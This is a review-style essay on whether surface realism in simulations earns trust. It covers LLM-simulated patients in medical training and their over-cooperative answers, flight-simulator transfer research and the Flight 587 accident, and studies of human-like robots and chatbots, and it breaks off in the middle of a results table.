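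Their group updated the analysis ten years later in *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), which included more studies. It kept the division into robot, person and context, and found significant predictors of trust in each, whereas the first analysis had found little evidence that the person mattered. Another pooled analysis, *A meta analysis of vulnerability and trust in human robot interaction*, recommends improving performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. That makes sense because people who already know a robot's record learn less from one more success.

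But trust can only follow results that the operator sees. If a robot drops a box, everyone present knows. An instructor who runs a simulated patient needs to know how the student will later do with a real patient, but most of her evidence is about the simulated conversation.

### How a language-model patient works

The simplest language-model patient is a page of instructions that gives the model an age, a complaint, a medical history and a manner. When students ask about something the page doesn't cover, the model makes something up. The instructions for one of BaHammam's patients gave an age but no date of birth, and when students asked for the date, the model gave one that didn't fit the age.

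AIPatient is a more elaborate system that tries to prevent this. Yu, Zhou and colleagues built it from 1,500 anonymised records of real hospital admissions (*Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents offer potential*, 2025). A language model extracted symptoms, past illnesses, allergies, and family and social history from the doctors' discharge summaries. The system stores these facts as a network of linked entries. For example, when a note records that both parents died of strokes, the system links the patient to an entry for the parents, and that entry to stroke.

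Six programs, each a language model with its own instructions, then handle the conversation. If a student asks how long the patient has had soreness in the chest, the system goes through these steps:

1. It restates the question in general terms, as a request for the duration of a symptom.
2. It turns the request into a formal database query.
3. It retrieves the matching facts, in this case soreness in the chest lasting six to eight months.
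4. A checking program compares the facts with the restated question. If they don't answer it, the system rephrases the question and tries again.
5. Another program writes a reply in the first person, in the manner of the patient's assigned personality.
6. The last program updates a summary of the conversation, so that later answers fit earlier ones.

The first four steps supply the facts and the fifth supplies most of the surface realism. The 32 personalities cover every combination of high and low scores on five traits. Yu and colleagues checked whether the personalities interfered with the facts and found that the replies lost a median of 2% of the information and never more than 6%.

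The system correctly answered 94.15% of 524 questions about 56 patient records. A language model without the network and the extra steps answered 68.94% correctly, and on family and social history it got 13% right, compared with 86% for the full system. On 40 cancer notes from a different source, the full system's accuracy fell to 81.04%.

An error rate of 6% is low, though a student who asked 30 questions of this kind would still get nearly two wrong answers on average. The 94.15% accuracy is a good reason to trust AIPatient to keep to a hospital record, but it is little evidence of whether the system can stand in for a patient. For this figure, the judges compared the facts it retrieved with the correct answers and did not assess whether a patient would talk that way. The overall figure also includes easy categories such as vital signs and admission details, on which every version of the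 system scored close to 100%. Real patients forget the names of their pills and misdate their operations, and few could recite their vital signs, so a perfect score would in some respects make the imitation worse.

### What students and doctors think of simulated patients

Yu and colleagues also asked 20 medical students to interview AIPatient and human volunteers playing the same cases. The interviews were by text, and the students didn't know which patients were human. They rated AIPatient 4.37 out of 5 for believable emotions and the volunteers 3.74. They also agreed more strongly that a session with AIPatient had improved their clinical reasoning (4.41, compared with 3.97 for the volunteers).

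It is a little odd that AIPatient's emotions were rated more believable than the human volunteers'. But the volunteers were not ill, and because they were typing, they could not wince or hesitate. AIPatient may have been the better imitation of a patient in text. Students are also still learning what frightened people sound like, so they aren't ideal judges of believable emotion.

A checklist showed that students obtained as much essential information from AIPatient as from the volunteers in most areas, and sometimes more. That could mean they interviewed it better, or that it was easier to interview. When interviewed afterwards, some students complained that AIPatient was wordy and handled unusual questions poorly.

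Users rated another simulated patient more highly for its medical content than for its realism. Jacobs, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multimodal Agentic AI in Medical Education*, gave students and general practitioners in the UK a spoken consultation with a simulated woman in her sixties who had noticed blood in her urine. They received 47 questionnaires, some from individuals and some from groups. Of the 46 that rated the medical content, 45 rated it as highly plausible, but the median score for realism was 3 out of 5. These ratings can differ because a list of symptoms can be medically sound while the conversation around it feels wrong.

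*Development and pilot evaluation of a large language model-based clinical simulation system* (Maimaris, Tedino and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which six trainee gastroenterologists each worked through 20 simulated cases and scored the system on four qualities. They rated educational value highest, at 4.57 out of 5, ahead of accuracy and realism, but the pilot didn't measure whether they learned anything.

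All of these ratings measure either plausibility or satisfaction. They help a developer learn whether students will tolerate the chatbot, and good ratings are fairly likely because people like human-like chatbots. They don't show that a trainee has become better at judging real patients.

### Examination results

A few studies have measured skill. The most encouraging result that Wang and colleagues cite comes from Z. Wang, T. T. Fan and colleagues, who in 2025 randomly assigned 56 students to practise history-taking either on GPT-simulated patients or through ordinary role play. The GPT group averaged 86.79 in a structured clinical examination, and the role-play group averaged 73.64.

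The gain was smaller in a study of third-year students at Xiangya Hospital in China. In *Effect of Large Language Model–Powered Virtual Standardized Patients on History-Taking* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), students could choose to practise on simulated patients in their spare time, alongside normal teaching. At the end of term, all of them interviewed a human actor while two examiners scored them. The researchers then matched 40 students who had practised with 40 similar students who hadn't. Those who had practised scored 3.98 points higher out of 100 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 7.40). Most of the gain was in what they asked, and only about one point in how they asked it.

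The students who practised were volunteers, so they may have been keener to begin with. He and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured trait could overturn the result without influencing volunteering very strongly. But when they put nine students who had signed up but barely practised back into the practice group and repeated the matching, the difference grew to 5.27 points. That increase is hard to explain by keenness alone, although the new matching also changed which students were compared.

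If practice caused the gain, students who practised more should have done better. They did slightly better, but the relationship disappeared once He and colleagues adjusted for the students' scores at the start of term.

The same data also bear on whether an instructor could trust the software's scores to decide which students were ready. The software scored every practice session, but students' average practice scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with their examination results, accounting for about 5% of the variation. They did not detectably improve on predictions from the starting scores alone. The correlation may understate the value of the practice scores, because each student faced one of four examination cases at random, and the hardest case lowered marks by about 16 points compared with the easiest. Even so, the practice scores would have given an instructor little help in predicting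 examination results.

Wang and colleagues ran a randomised trial at a UK medical school, so volunteers could not choose their own group. They assigned 50 students by coin toss, 22 to the SimPatient chatbot and 28 to a control group. Both groups received the usual teaching, and the chatbot group was also supposed to complete at least ten sessions of 20 minutes or more over three months. Examiners scored communication skills before and after.

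Both groups improved. The extra gain from the chatbot was 4.42 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −13.61 to 22.44, so the trial can't rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The students who used SimPatient and answered the survey rated it 7.6 out of 10, so a school could easily have a popular tool without knowing whether it works. SimPatient ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now rather old model, and a better one might help students more.

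*Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) compared a talking AI patient with human actors. Wang and colleagues report that the 378 students rated their own communication skills higher after both kinds of training, but that the AI did slightly worse than the actors. Self-ratings don't establish which method taught more.

In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, students who practised on AI patients scored higher afterwards than those who practised with actors, mainly on the content of their interviews. They had also completed more rounds of practice in the same time. The advantage shrank when the researchers adjusted for that and for the students' starting level. The AI patient's main advantage may therefore be its constant availability, in which case a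 less lifelike patient that was equally available might do nearly as well.

Hardly any studies have followed students from simulated patients to real ones. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of research relevant to international dental students, found none. The closest attempt is a 2020 study by Shorey and colleagues in Singapore, listed in *AI-Powered Simulation for Nursing Education*. Student nurses practised on virtual patients before their clinical placements, and the researchers later interviewed clinical instructors about how the students communicated. There was no control group, so the instructors couldn't tell what the practice had contributed. It is still unknown whether training with language-model patients transfers to the ward.

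### Patients who answer too well

The faults researchers have found in simulated patients give some reason to worry about transfer. BaHammam searched all 16 conversations between the dental students and the simulated patients, which ran on GPT-4o, for replies that no real patient would give. He was the only judge, and his two rounds of ratings agreed only moderately, but the quotations are convincing enough on their own.

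The simulated patients volunteered too much, especially when the question was vague. When one group typed "Associated septoms?", the patient reported no swelling, fever or sensitivity to pressure. A student who gets used to this could stop asking about symptoms one at a time, and might then assume that a real patient who doesn't mention a fever doesn't have one.

The simulated patients also understood dental jargon. Asked about "parafunctional habits", one said it had none, and when the students checked, it correctly explained that the term meant things like grinding or clenching the teeth. A real patient might well say no without understanding the question. The student would then write down a wrong answer without knowing it, because the simulated patients she had practiced with had always understood the term.

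Another simulated patient told students that it had no unusual tooth morphology, which a dentist finds out by examining the teeth. The patients also never asked students what they meant, even when a question was unclear. A student could therefore think her questions were clear when the model had only guessed her meaning correctly.

BaHammam suggests that the cause is that companies train commercial models to be as helpful as possible, whereas a good simulated patient has to be unhelpful at the right times. Better instructions can address part of this, and he also proposes a separate program to block questions a patient couldn't answer. A system like AIPatient would need a similar safeguard, because it has access to a whole hospital record and includes a checking step that looks for an answer.

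A simulated patient's excessive cooperation matters most in difficult conversations. *AI-simulated clinical consultations* (Saggar, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2026) had ChatGPT play both patient and doctor in four children's health scenarios, which three paediatric consultants and three experienced patient volunteers then judged. In one scenario, the patient was a teenage girl who had harmed herself. When the doctor asked a first gentle question, she described the quarrel that led to it, what she had done and her regret. The judges noted that real patients hesitate. A trainee who had practised on her might give a silent teenager too little time, or conclude that there was nothing more to tell.

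The consultants also found that the simulated patients changed their minds too easily. In one scenario, a mother feared that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. If she changes her mind after hearing the evidence, a trainee could learn that evidence is enough, and be unprepared for a parent who hears the same facts and still refuses. Saggar and colleagues used an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and had two chatbots talk to each other, which probably led to more agreement than there would be between a chatbot and a student. But BaHammam's newer model showed a similar tendency to be helpful.

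Software that scores the student can add to the false reassurance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models in Medical Training Evaluation*, asked ChatGPT to play a patient with inflammatory bowel disease and then mark the interview. Without detailed marking criteria, it gave an interview of casual, irrelevant questions 74.7 out of 100, compared with 85 for a good one. In a second test, with a proper marking scheme, rewriting the instructions cut the average scoring error from about 30% to 6%. Instructors can therefore correct this fault, provided they test the software on a bad interview.

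He and colleagues raise the related concern that unsupervised practice could teach students to be dismissive, because people are often ruder to chatbots than to each other. Nothing in BaHammam's sessions would have discouraged dismissiveness. For example, the patient answered the message "Ur birthday" with just a date.

The students rated the sessions highly, with a median score of 5 out of 5 on most questions about satisfaction and 4 on most questions about their confidence. Yet the patients had accepted jargon in almost every conversation and had never asked what a question meant. An instructor who relied on the questionnaires would have had no reason to read the transcripts.

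## The view that appearance and function must match

BaHammam's simulated dental patients talked convincingly but reacted in ways that no real patient would. According to a view drawn from research on training simulators, people make mistakes when surface realism exceeds functional fidelity, because a lifelike appearance leads them to take the simulation's reactions at face value. On this view, neither realism nor a lack of it does harm by itself.

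This view differs from naive realism, which blames faith in lifelike appearance itself. The evidence that appearance and function must match comes from comparisons of cheap and costly simulators, and from the crash of an airliner whose pilot had practised in a convincing simulator that responded wrongly. Designers long assumed that more realism was better. *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations* (2020) describes how they tried to duplicate the real setting as closely as they could, until a growing number of findings called that approach into question.

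### Measuring transfer of training

Transfer of training is the effect that practice in one setting has on performance in another. To measure it, researchers compare people who practised on a simulator with people who trained only on the real thing, and record how much real practice each group needs to reach the same standard. The simplest measure, percent transfer, is the share of real practice that the simulator saves. But it ignores how long people spent on the simulator, as Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997), in *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, point out. The transfer effectiveness ratio takes that time into account:

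$$\text{TER} = \frac{C - E}{T}$$

Here *C* is the hours of real practice people need without the simulator, *E* is the hours they need after using it, and *T* is the hours they spent on it.

In *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*, Povenmire and Roscoe (1972) calculated the ratio for beginners learning to fly a light aircraft at the University of Illinois. They randomly assigned the students to 0, 3, 7 or 11 hours in a ground trainer.

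| Hours in trainer | Flight hours needed to pass | Flight hours saved | Saved per trainer hour (TER) | Saved per additional trainer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.42 | | | |
| 3 | 40.26 | 5.16 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 7 | 38.62 | 6.80 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| 11 | 37.93 | 7.49 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

For the students who spent three hours in the trainer, the ratio is (45.42 − 40.26) / 3, or 1.72 flight hours saved per trainer hour. Later hours saved much less. An hour in the trainer cost $16 and an hour in the aircraft $22, including the instructor, so another trainer hour was worth paying for only if it saved at least 0.73 of a flight hour. Povenmire and Roscoe put the break-even point between the fourth and fifth trainer hours.

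The ratio depends on the course as well as the machine. In an earlier experiment with the same model of trainer, 11 hours of use saved 11.0 flight hours, compared with 7.2 in this experiment on a similar measure. The difference could be due to chance, but Povenmire and Roscoe suspected that instructors had lost patience with trainers that kept breaking down.

The ratio can also be negative. If students had needed 48.42 flight hours after three hours in the trainer, it would have been −1, meaning that each hour in the trainer added an hour to the flight time they needed. *Safety Recommendation* (2004), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, defines negative training as training that leaves people performing worse on the job than they would have without it.

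A trainer that looks crude can still save flight time on some exercises and add to it on others. Taylor and colleagues tested one built from an ordinary personal computer. Such devices reproduce a cockpit's displays, switches and outside view poorly. The trainer saved between 15% and more than 40% of flight time on some instrument-flying exercises, mostly where it introduced new tasks. On others it saved no time, or students needed up to 25% more. An average for the whole course would have hidden those losses. A ratio based on the time students need to pass a test would also miss a bad habit that matters only in a rare emergency.

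Trainees' opinions of a simulator can't replace measuring whether their training transfers to the real task. Pilots accept a simulation more readily and fly it better when the simulator moves, but *Objective Fidelity Evaluation in Multisensory Virtual Environments* points out that neither result is evidence that they will fly a real aircraft better.

### What costlier realism adds

Most studies of medical simulators compare them with no training, so they can't show whether realism helps. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity simulators, which can cost close to six figures, with low-fidelity ones. The studies covered listening to the heart and lungs, surgical techniques, and complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator consistently worked better than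 no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the high-fidelity kind, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%.

In *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014) argued that medical educators should drop the word "fidelity" because it is mostly used to mean physical resemblance. They proposed replacing it with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", which correspond closely to surface realism and functional fidelity, and they urged designers to concentrate on function. Their argument draws on their experience of a large review, but adds no effect sizes to those of Norman and colleagues.

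Instructors use chicken breast to teach trainees to find a blood vessel with ultrasound. *Using clinical simulation to study how to improve quality and safety* notes that it looks and feels nothing like a human body but has the physical properties that the exercise needs. Distinguishing appearance from function is useful here because a ranking of simulators by appearance would put chicken breast at the bottom, even though it suits this exercise.

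The reviews are limited evidence for several reasons. A study that finds no significant difference may have had too few participants, although the small average differences make it unlikely that the studies missed a large benefit. The labels "high" and "low" are also crude. If a cheap simulator responds as well as an expensive one, equal results show only that the extra surface realism taught little, but if it responds worse, equal results would also count against the importance of function. None of the three skill areas was conversation, in which trainees may have to learn to handle a patient's tone and hesitation.

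Some clinicians also value realistic surroundings. In the interview study *Authentic roles matter*, anaesthesiologists and intensive-care nurses felt that they learned more transferable skills when they trained in their own workplace with their own equipment. The study recorded their impressions and did not measure whether the skills transferred. An earlier study of maternity staff, which it cites, found less of a preference for either setting. Familiar equipment can also serve a practical purpose, since someone who has practised with it knows where everything is.

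The larger gap in the argument is that a feature can waste money without misleading anyone. In the studies that Norman and colleagues reviewed, people learned from the realistic simulators, and there was no sign that realism had harmed them. Even when realism does hinder learning, the reason may not be misplaced trust. *Simulation-based education in urology* suggests that too much realistic detail can distract and overload beginners. *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education*, a review of ship simulators, is more relevant to trust because it warns that high fidelity may lead to biases such as overconfidence. An accident investigation is the best source for a detailed case of a convincing simulator that may have taught something false.

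### The crash of Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York for Santo Domingo, one minute and 40 seconds behind a Japan Air Lines Boeing 747. The first officer was flying. Large aircraft leave swirling air behind them, called wake turbulence, and Flight 587 met the 747's wake twice. The first encounter was brief and minor. The second came 15 seconds later, during a left turn, and would have rolled the aircraft only about 10 degrees further left if nobody had touched the controls.

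The first officer turned the control wheel sharply to the right and pressed the right rudder pedal. The rudder, the hinged rear part of the tail fin, swings the nose left or right. Over the next six and a half seconds, he pushed the pedals fully one way and then the other several times. The aircraft slid further and further sideways until the force reached about twice the fin's certified limit and the fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five people on the ground died.

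The NTSB's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), concludes that the pedal movements alone caused the dangerous motion. If the first officer had stopped moving the pedals at any time before the fin broke off, the aircraft would have straightened itself out.

He had trained in the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which taught pilots to recover from extreme attitudes. The airline had good reason to teach this, because loss of control was the leading cause of accidents to large airliners. Between November 1997 and December 2000, he attended the simulator part four times. One exercise went as follows:

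1. The instructor told the pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy jet, sometimes specifically a 747, and gave the usual warning about its wake.
2. During the climb, the simulated aircraft shook slightly and rolled about 10 degrees to one side.
3. It then rolled steeply to the other side. The software disabled the wheel and rudder pedals until the aircraft had banked 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed.
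4. Control returned gradually over the next 1.3 seconds, while momentum carried the aircraft to a bank of 90 degrees or more.
5. The pilots recovered.

The software disabled the controls so that every pilot would practise recovering from a 90-degree bank. In *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, Ivey points out that pilots did not know the software was doing this. Meanwhile, instructors told them to react quickly.

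### What the exercise could teach

In 2002, six pilots from the investigation tried the exercise. In four of the trials, investigators told them which controls to use, from part of the wheel's travel and no rudder to full wheel and full rudder. The average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees with every method. On their first attempt, when they had to use the method taught in the airline's classroom course, three of the six recovered before the bank reached 90 degrees, so pilots had some influence on the outcome. But the exercise gave them little chance to learn how strongly the aircraft would respond to each control.

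| | In the simulator | In a real A300-600 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank after meeting a wake | 90 degrees or more | Usually 30 degrees or less in pilots' reports, and never more than 60 |
| Initial effect of wheel and pedals | None | Immediate roll from the wheel, and a strong but delayed roll from the rudder |
| Pedal travel at 240 knots | 10.3 to 18.9 degrees when pilots pushed fully | Limited to 7.9 degrees |
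| Sideways forces on the pilot | Not reproduced | Strong after large pedal movements |

A pilot could reasonably infer from the exercise that a wake can overpower an airliner and that large control movements do little at first. He might also learn to hold the controls at their limits until they took effect, which worked in the simulator. In the air, the same movements would have a large effect at once, and a pilot who expected them to do little might attribute the motion to the wake.

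The NTSB thinks this may have happened on Flight 587. The aircraft rolled and swung to the right in response to the first officer's initial movements. If he thought the wake had caused this, pushing hard to the left would have seemed correct. The motion would also have resembled the exercise, in which a small roll to one side came before a huge one to the other.

The rudder made it harder for the pilot to notice the mistake. A rudder rolls an airliner indirectly, by making the plane slide sideways, and the roll can continue in the old direction after the pilot reverses the pedals. At 240 knots, the pedals also reached their stops after about 30% of the travel he had felt when checking them on the ground, so he may have thought he was using only a fraction of the rudder's power.

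### How far the accident supports the view

In its ninth finding, the board said the exercise "could have caused" the first officer to have an exaggerated view of wakes and to associate them with aggressive recovery. It also said he could have learned to use the controls in ways that would produce a surprising response in flight. Investigators couldn't establish what he was thinking, and they identified other causes.

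One was his tendency to overreact to wakes. In 1997, he had pushed the rudder pedals hard from side to side after a Boeing 727 he was flying met a wake. When the captain objected, he insisted that the airline's programme had taught him to do so. He had by then attended its classroom course, which encouraged pilots to use the rudder to help control roll, but he hadn't yet done the simulator exercise, so the exercise can't have created the habit, though it may have reinforced it.

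The aircraft's design was another factor. Its pedals needed the least force of any airliner the investigators compared, and they became more sensitive as the aircraft flew faster. Pilots had not received adequate training in this. The board gave the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal movements as the probable cause, and listed the rudder design and parts of the training programme as contributing factors. Two of its five members objected to listing the design first. They argued that the rudder system had caused no trouble in some 16 million hours of testing and use until a pilot with this training flew it.

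The airline's training managers were the simulator's operators, and they trusted it as a stand-in for the aircraft. They had some reason to. The manager of simulation engineering said that the exercises stayed within the range of valid data and that the airline hadn't changed the manufacturers' aerodynamic figures. But in one exercise the software ignored the pilots' controls, and while it did, accurate aerodynamics couldn't teach them how the aircraft responds to those controls. A manager who asked only whether the simulator was accurate could have missed this fault.

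In 1997, the chief test pilot at Airbus wrote to colleagues that flight simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", which occur when an aircraft slides sideways through the air. He had also discussed his views on simulators with American Airlines. The same year, one of the airline's directors wrote that training for flight at steep angles to the airflow was very likely to give pilots false confidence, because the simulators did not behave like the aircraft.

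The board's 18th finding comes closest to the view that appearance and function must match. The board wrote that simulators without motion, or simple computer displays, may be more appropriate for teaching pilots about such emergencies, "with less danger of introducing incorrect information". This was a judgement about risk, and the board asked the regulator to look into it. The board had no experiment comparing what pilots learned from a full simulator with what they learned from a plain screen. A screen that ignored the pilot's commands could also teach the false lesson that wakes overpower airliners.

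American fixed the exercise without switching to a simpler simulator. Instructors now put the simulated aircraft into an extreme attitude, freeze it to discuss the situation, and then hand it to the pilot. They no longer tell pilots that they are taking off behind a heavy jet. This fits the view that appearance and function must match, since an operator can repair the function instead of reducing the realism. But it also suggests that much of the harm came from the false story and from controls that the software had secretly disabled. If instructors had told pilots about the disabled controls, the same simulator would have been much less misleading.

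### What the view predicts for imitated people

The flight simulator's aircraft responded too little to the pilot, who could learn to push too hard. Simulated patients can instead respond too much, as Saggar and colleagues' simulated mother did when she gave up her fear of a vaccine too easily. Both simulations misrepresent how much effect a person's actions have.

Language models also make a mismatch more likely, because they produce fluent speech by default, while developers have to add reluctance, misunderstanding and stubbornness deliberately. Simulated users in software testing can likewise be too cooperative.

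The view predicts that a fluent partner with unrealistic reactions will mislead people more than a plainly artificial partner with the same reactions. Suppose an instructor wants to know how many of 100 trainees could get a reticent patient to talk. She watches them practise on a simulated patient and combines what she sees with what she already believed:

$$\text{estimate} = w\,s + (1 - w)\,p$$

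Here *s* is the number who succeed with the simulated patient, *p* is the number she would have guessed without watching, and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the simulation. On this view, surface realism raises *w*, while functional fidelity determines whether she should give *s* that much weight.

Say that 40 trainees would succeed with a real patient, and that she would have guessed 50. She gives a plain text patient a weight of 0.5 and a fluent speaking one a weight of 0.9. (These figures are invented.)

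| | Realistic reactions: 40 succeed in practice | Too cooperative: 90 succeed in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text patient | Estimate 45, or 5 too high | Estimate 70, or 30 too high |
| Fluent speaking patient | Estimate 41, or 1 too high | Estimate 86, or 46 too high |

Fluency improves her estimate slightly when the patient's reactions are realistic, because it leads her to rely on good evidence, but it makes her estimate much worse when the patient is too cooperative. An overly cooperative patient misleads her even without fluency, which fits the finding that simple flight trainers can also do harm.

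The prediction for trainees is similar. Those who practise on a fluent, overly cooperative simulated patient should do worse with a reticent actor than those who practise on a plain chatbot that gives the same replies, because the first group would be more likely to assume that what worked in practice will work on people.

### What would refute it

An experiment could test this by presenting the same practice conversations to instructors as either plain text or natural speech. The simulated patient would react realistically in half the conversations and be too cooperative in the other half. The trainees would later interview actors, and the researchers would compare the trainees' results with the instructors' estimates.

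If the plain and fluent versions of the cooperative patient led to equally inflated estimates, the bad reactions alone would explain the inflation, and the view would be wrong about appearance. If the fluent patient inflated estimates just as much when its reactions were realistic, naive realism would be the better explanation. If instructors judged the cooperative patient more accurately when it spoke fluently, perhaps because natural speech made its odd reactions stand out, the effect would be the opposite of what the view predicts. The studies that Norman and colleagues reviewed can't settle the matter because they compared trainees' performance, not how accurately instructors predicted it.

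Researchers would also have to decide what counts as function before seeing the results, or they could make the view fit any outcome. This is harder for a conversation than for an aircraft. *A Framework for the Testing and Validation of Simulated Environments* argues that the fidelity a simulation needs depends on what it is meant to teach. For example, a golf swing simulator has to allow realistic movements, but a simulator for a purely mental task may not need to. A simulated patient's pauses may be only appearance if the student just has to collect a list of symptoms, but they are part of the function if the student has to learn when to stay silent.

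## Does human-like design raise trust beyond what a machine has earned?

The last example rested on the assumption that the instructor would give more weight to a fluent simulated patient than to a plain one. Naive realism rests on a similar assumption. Both assumptions imply that people will trust a machine more when it seems more human, even if it works no better. If trust instead follows results, a human-like design should make little difference, or stop making one once people have seen the machine at work.

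Researchers can test this by giving people machines that do the same things but look, sound or write differently. Any extra trust in the more human-like machine is then unearned, meaning that better performance can't explain it. Berger and colleagues found that many people start out relying on AI too little, so this extra trust isn't necessarily overtrust. In these experiments, human-like design has usually raised trust in robots. Names, photos and friendly wording have raised trust in text chatbots much less, although adding a voice made people think a chatbot's answers were more accurate.

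### Human-like robots

*A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) pooled 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. It covered human-like design specifically, which Hancock and colleagues had grouped with other robot attributes.

Human-like design raised trust (*d* = 0.726), so the average person who met the more human-like robot trusted it more than about 77% of those who met the plainer one trusted theirs. The confidence interval runs from 0.216 to 1.235, equivalent to 59% and 89%, so the effect could be small or very large but is unlikely to be zero. People also thought the human-like robots were more intelligent (*d* = 0.647), but they did not consistently perform better with them. The estimate for task performance was 0.259, with an interval that includes zero.

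Naive realism predicts this pattern, in which trust and perceived intelligence rise more clearly than performance. But it doesn't show that people relied on the robots too much. A shop assistant might trust Pepper more because its large eyes make it seem clever, and still answer all the difficult questions herself.

The benefits also depended on the robot's job. Across all the outcomes that Roesler and colleagues examined, human-like design helped consistently with social robots, but not with service or industrial ones. One likely reason is that a social robot's job includes being pleasant company. A face doesn't help a factory arm weld, though eyes that turn towards the arm's next position might help the person standing beside it. Pepper does both social and service work, so its face could be useful in a care home but not in a shop.

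### The uncanny valley

Making a robot more human-like may eventually make people like it less. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a robot looks almost human. He suggested that liking then drops sharply and recovers only when people can no longer tell the robot from a person. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley. He based the idea on his own experience and conjecture.

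*Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, tested the idea on 131 ratings of real robots. Liking rose with human-likeness and levelled off about three-quarters of the way up the scale. The expected drop did not appear, but it would have been hard to detect because average ratings of human-likeness almost never exceeded 3.5 out of 5, and a third of the ratings were for Nao, the small humanoid that Kopecka and Such also used. The samples had a median of only 21 people, mostly students and university staff.

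Liking a robot is also different from trusting it to do a job. If the uncanny valley exists, it might even protect people from overtrust, because someone who finds a robot creepy is less likely to trust it without good reason.

### A chatbot experiment in six countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with chatbots. The researchers first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat for about four minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. Participants knew they were talking to a machine, and the researchers had instructed it not to pretend to be human. Even so, 68% rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75% rated it as conscious.

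The second figure probably reflects the questionnaire more than people's beliefs. When the researchers asked an open question about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. Participants more often mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used these answers to design an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two things independently:

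- **Design.** The human-like version had a name, such as Alex, and a picture of a person. It wrote informally, used emojis, and varied its speed and the length of its replies. The plain version had a picture of a robot and a neutral, steady manner.
- **Sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other version kept to facts and the task.

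People rated the chatbot with both human-like features 0.386 points more human-like, on a scale from 1 to 5, than the chatbot with neither. Each feature alone added about 0.2 points. People also sent more messages to the version with both features (*d* = 0.25), but it also wrote more, which may have encouraged them. They did not rate it as significantly more competent or intelligent, and across the six countries combined they did not report trusting it more.

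Participants then played a trust game with the chatbot for a small amount of real money:

1. The player received 100 points and decided how many to send to the chatbot.
2. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent.
3. The chatbot decided how much to give back.

A player who sent 60 points kept 40, and the chatbot received 180. If it returned half, the player ended up with 130 points, but if it returned nothing, she had only 40. Sending points left the player better off only if the chatbot returned more than a third of what it received.

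People entrusted almost the same amount to the most and least human-like versions (*d* = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly ±0.11, so the experiment rules out all but a very small average effect on this measure.

The rules may have made an effect less likely, however, because the researchers told players that the chatbot would try to maximise its own points. A player who took this literally would send nothing, since a selfish partner in a single round has no reason to give anything back. This warning could have outweighed a few minutes of friendly conversation. But warmth is supposed to make people expect kindness, so the game still gave warmth a reasonable chance to have an effect.

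The results also varied between countries. In Brazil, people exposed to human-like features reported more trust and were more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend. In Japan, the human-like design without the added sociability lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe these results as exploratory, for good reason. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect fairly large effects but not small ones. The comparisons covered six countries, three human-like versions and six outcomes, or 108 estimates. If human-like design had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still look significant by chance. The Brazilian and Japanese findings are worth testing again, but they aren't yet reliable enough to guide chatbot design.

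The researchers also intended to register their plan for the second study in advance, but an upload problem prevented it. This matters less for the main trust result than for the country results, because few researchers would selectively report an effect so close to zero (*d* = 0.002).

### Advisers with names and faces

Two 2026 studies tested human-like cues on machines that gave advice. In both, the cues made the machines seem more human but did not detectably change how much people trusted the machines or followed their advice.

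Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, gave 1,256 people, mostly in the United States, an imaginary scenario in which they asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot was named either David or "bot" with a number, had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, and wrote either like a friendly person or like a machine. Participants then rated how human-like it was, their cognitive trust (confidence in its competence) and their affective trust (which rests on its apparent care and goodwill).

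Friendly writing made the chatbot seem more human. The photo had a smaller effect, at the edge of statistical significance, and the name had none. A name is one of the easiest features to add, and people often mention it in discussions of human-like AI, but calling a chatbot David apparently does very little if its writing is still impersonal. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed either kind of trust.

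Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how people used AI advice. Each participant, recruited in Japan, judged 50 cases on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, read advice from three AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Tsuchiya and Baba compared 88 participants whose advisers had faces, names and a conversational tone with 89 people from an earlier experiment who had seen plain advisers.

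| Share of disagreements in which people switched to the AI majority's answer | Plain advisers | Human-like advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
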